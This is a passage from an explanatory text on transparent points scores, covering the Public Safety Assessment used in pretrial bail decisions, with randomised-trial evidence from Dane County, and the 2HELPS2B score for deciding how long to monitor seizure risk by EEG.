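In many parts of the United States, judges who decide whether to release an arrested person before trial see a points score called the Public Safety Assessment. It has nine inputs, covering age, the current charge and criminal history, and its developers have published all the weights, so a lawyer can check the total on paper. On the scale for the risk of missing court, for example, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for an earlier conviction and one for a missed court date more than two years ago. A single missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four.

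Local officials write a table that converts a defendant's score into a recommendation, such as release on a signed promise to return or a demand for cash bail. They set the cut-offs by judging how much risk to accept, so two counties could make different recommendations for people with the same score.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested the assessment in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and published an analysis of preliminary data in 2023. Staff calculated the score for every case, and the case number determined whether the judge saw it. The judge saw the score in 948 of the 1,891 first arrests in the data. The judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of the cases with the score and about a quarter of those without it.

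Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in a later analysis first posted in 2024, compared the decisions with the recommendations. Their counts give these shares of cases in which the judge demanded cash bail:

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |

The score influenced judges' decisions, which matched its recommendation in about 70% of cases when judges did not see it and about 76% when they did. The overall share of cash bail decisions barely changed because the recommendations made judges more lenient with some people and harsher with others.

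Agreement is not accuracy, and accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues dealt with this by using the random assignment. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble if released, so every extra one whom judges release is one fewer on whom they impose bail needlessly. The change in the share of wrong decisions is therefore

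$$\Delta(\text{wrong decisions}) = \Delta(\text{released, then trouble}) - \Delta(\text{released, no trouble})$$

Each term on the right is a share of all cases in a group, and researchers can observe both. Suppose showing judges the score lowered the first share from 20% to 19% and raised the second from 55% to 56%. Wrong decisions would then fall by two percentage points, although nobody could identify every person who received bail needlessly.

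On the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the score. Its recommendations also included unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people. Imai and colleagues had found that the score had little effect on racial differences in the judges' own decisions, and had found only suggestive evidence that it widened a difference between men and women.

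The trial was needed to find this out, because nobody could have learned from the published weights how judges would respond. It compared a readable score with no score, so it doesn't show whether readability made a difference. Both groups of judges might have behaved the same way if the weights had been hidden. Part of the harshness may come from Dane County's table of recommendations. The judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases without seeing the score, while the table recommended it in about 36%. Different cut-offs would have changed the table's figure without altering any of the weights. The assessment is still used far more widely than this evidence covers. New Jersey, for example, adopted it statewide in 2017.

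### A seizure score in hospitals

The 2HELPS2B score has a better record. Many seriously ill patients have seizures that only an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can detect. Continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals need to know which patients can safely stop. Struck, Ustun and colleagues published the score in 2017. They derived it from 5,427 recordings, using a method for creating points scores that Ustun had developed with Rudin.

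The name 2HELPS2B summarizes how to calculate the score. A patient gets one point each for a repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (2H); isolated epileptic discharges (E); certain patterns associated with seizures, such as repeated discharges on one side of the brain (L); extra features that make a pattern look more like a seizure (P); and an earlier seizure (S). Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges add two points (2B). The risk of a seizure is about 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two and 50% with three. These percentages are the same as on the clinic's invented score for missed appointments because both scores use the same logistic curve.

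In 2020, Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six centres. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 in the original data, and chance could explain the difference. They also turned the score into a rule for how long to monitor each patient, by working out when the remaining risk fell below 5%. An hour was enough for patients with no points and 12 hours for patients with one, while those with two or more needed at least 24.

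The effect on care is less certain than the accuracy of the predictions. The developers estimated that the score had reduced monitoring per patient by about 64% at two American hospitals, which would let the same equipment serve nearly three times as many people. They estimated the savings at $6.1 million in 2018. These estimates did not come from a randomised trial, and shorter monitoring benefits patients only if it does not miss seizures that matter. Neurologists were still using the score in research on portable EEG equipment in 2024.

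The short formula is practical because a doctor can remember it and calculate the risk at the bedside. But someone still has to recognise the patterns on the recording, and a mistake there produces a wrong score however simple the addition is. A black box that read the recording directly might avoid some of those mistakes or make new ones. To compare the two, hospitals could randomly assign patients to monitoring guided by the formula or by the black box, then count the hours of monitoring, the seizures missed and the patients who recovered.
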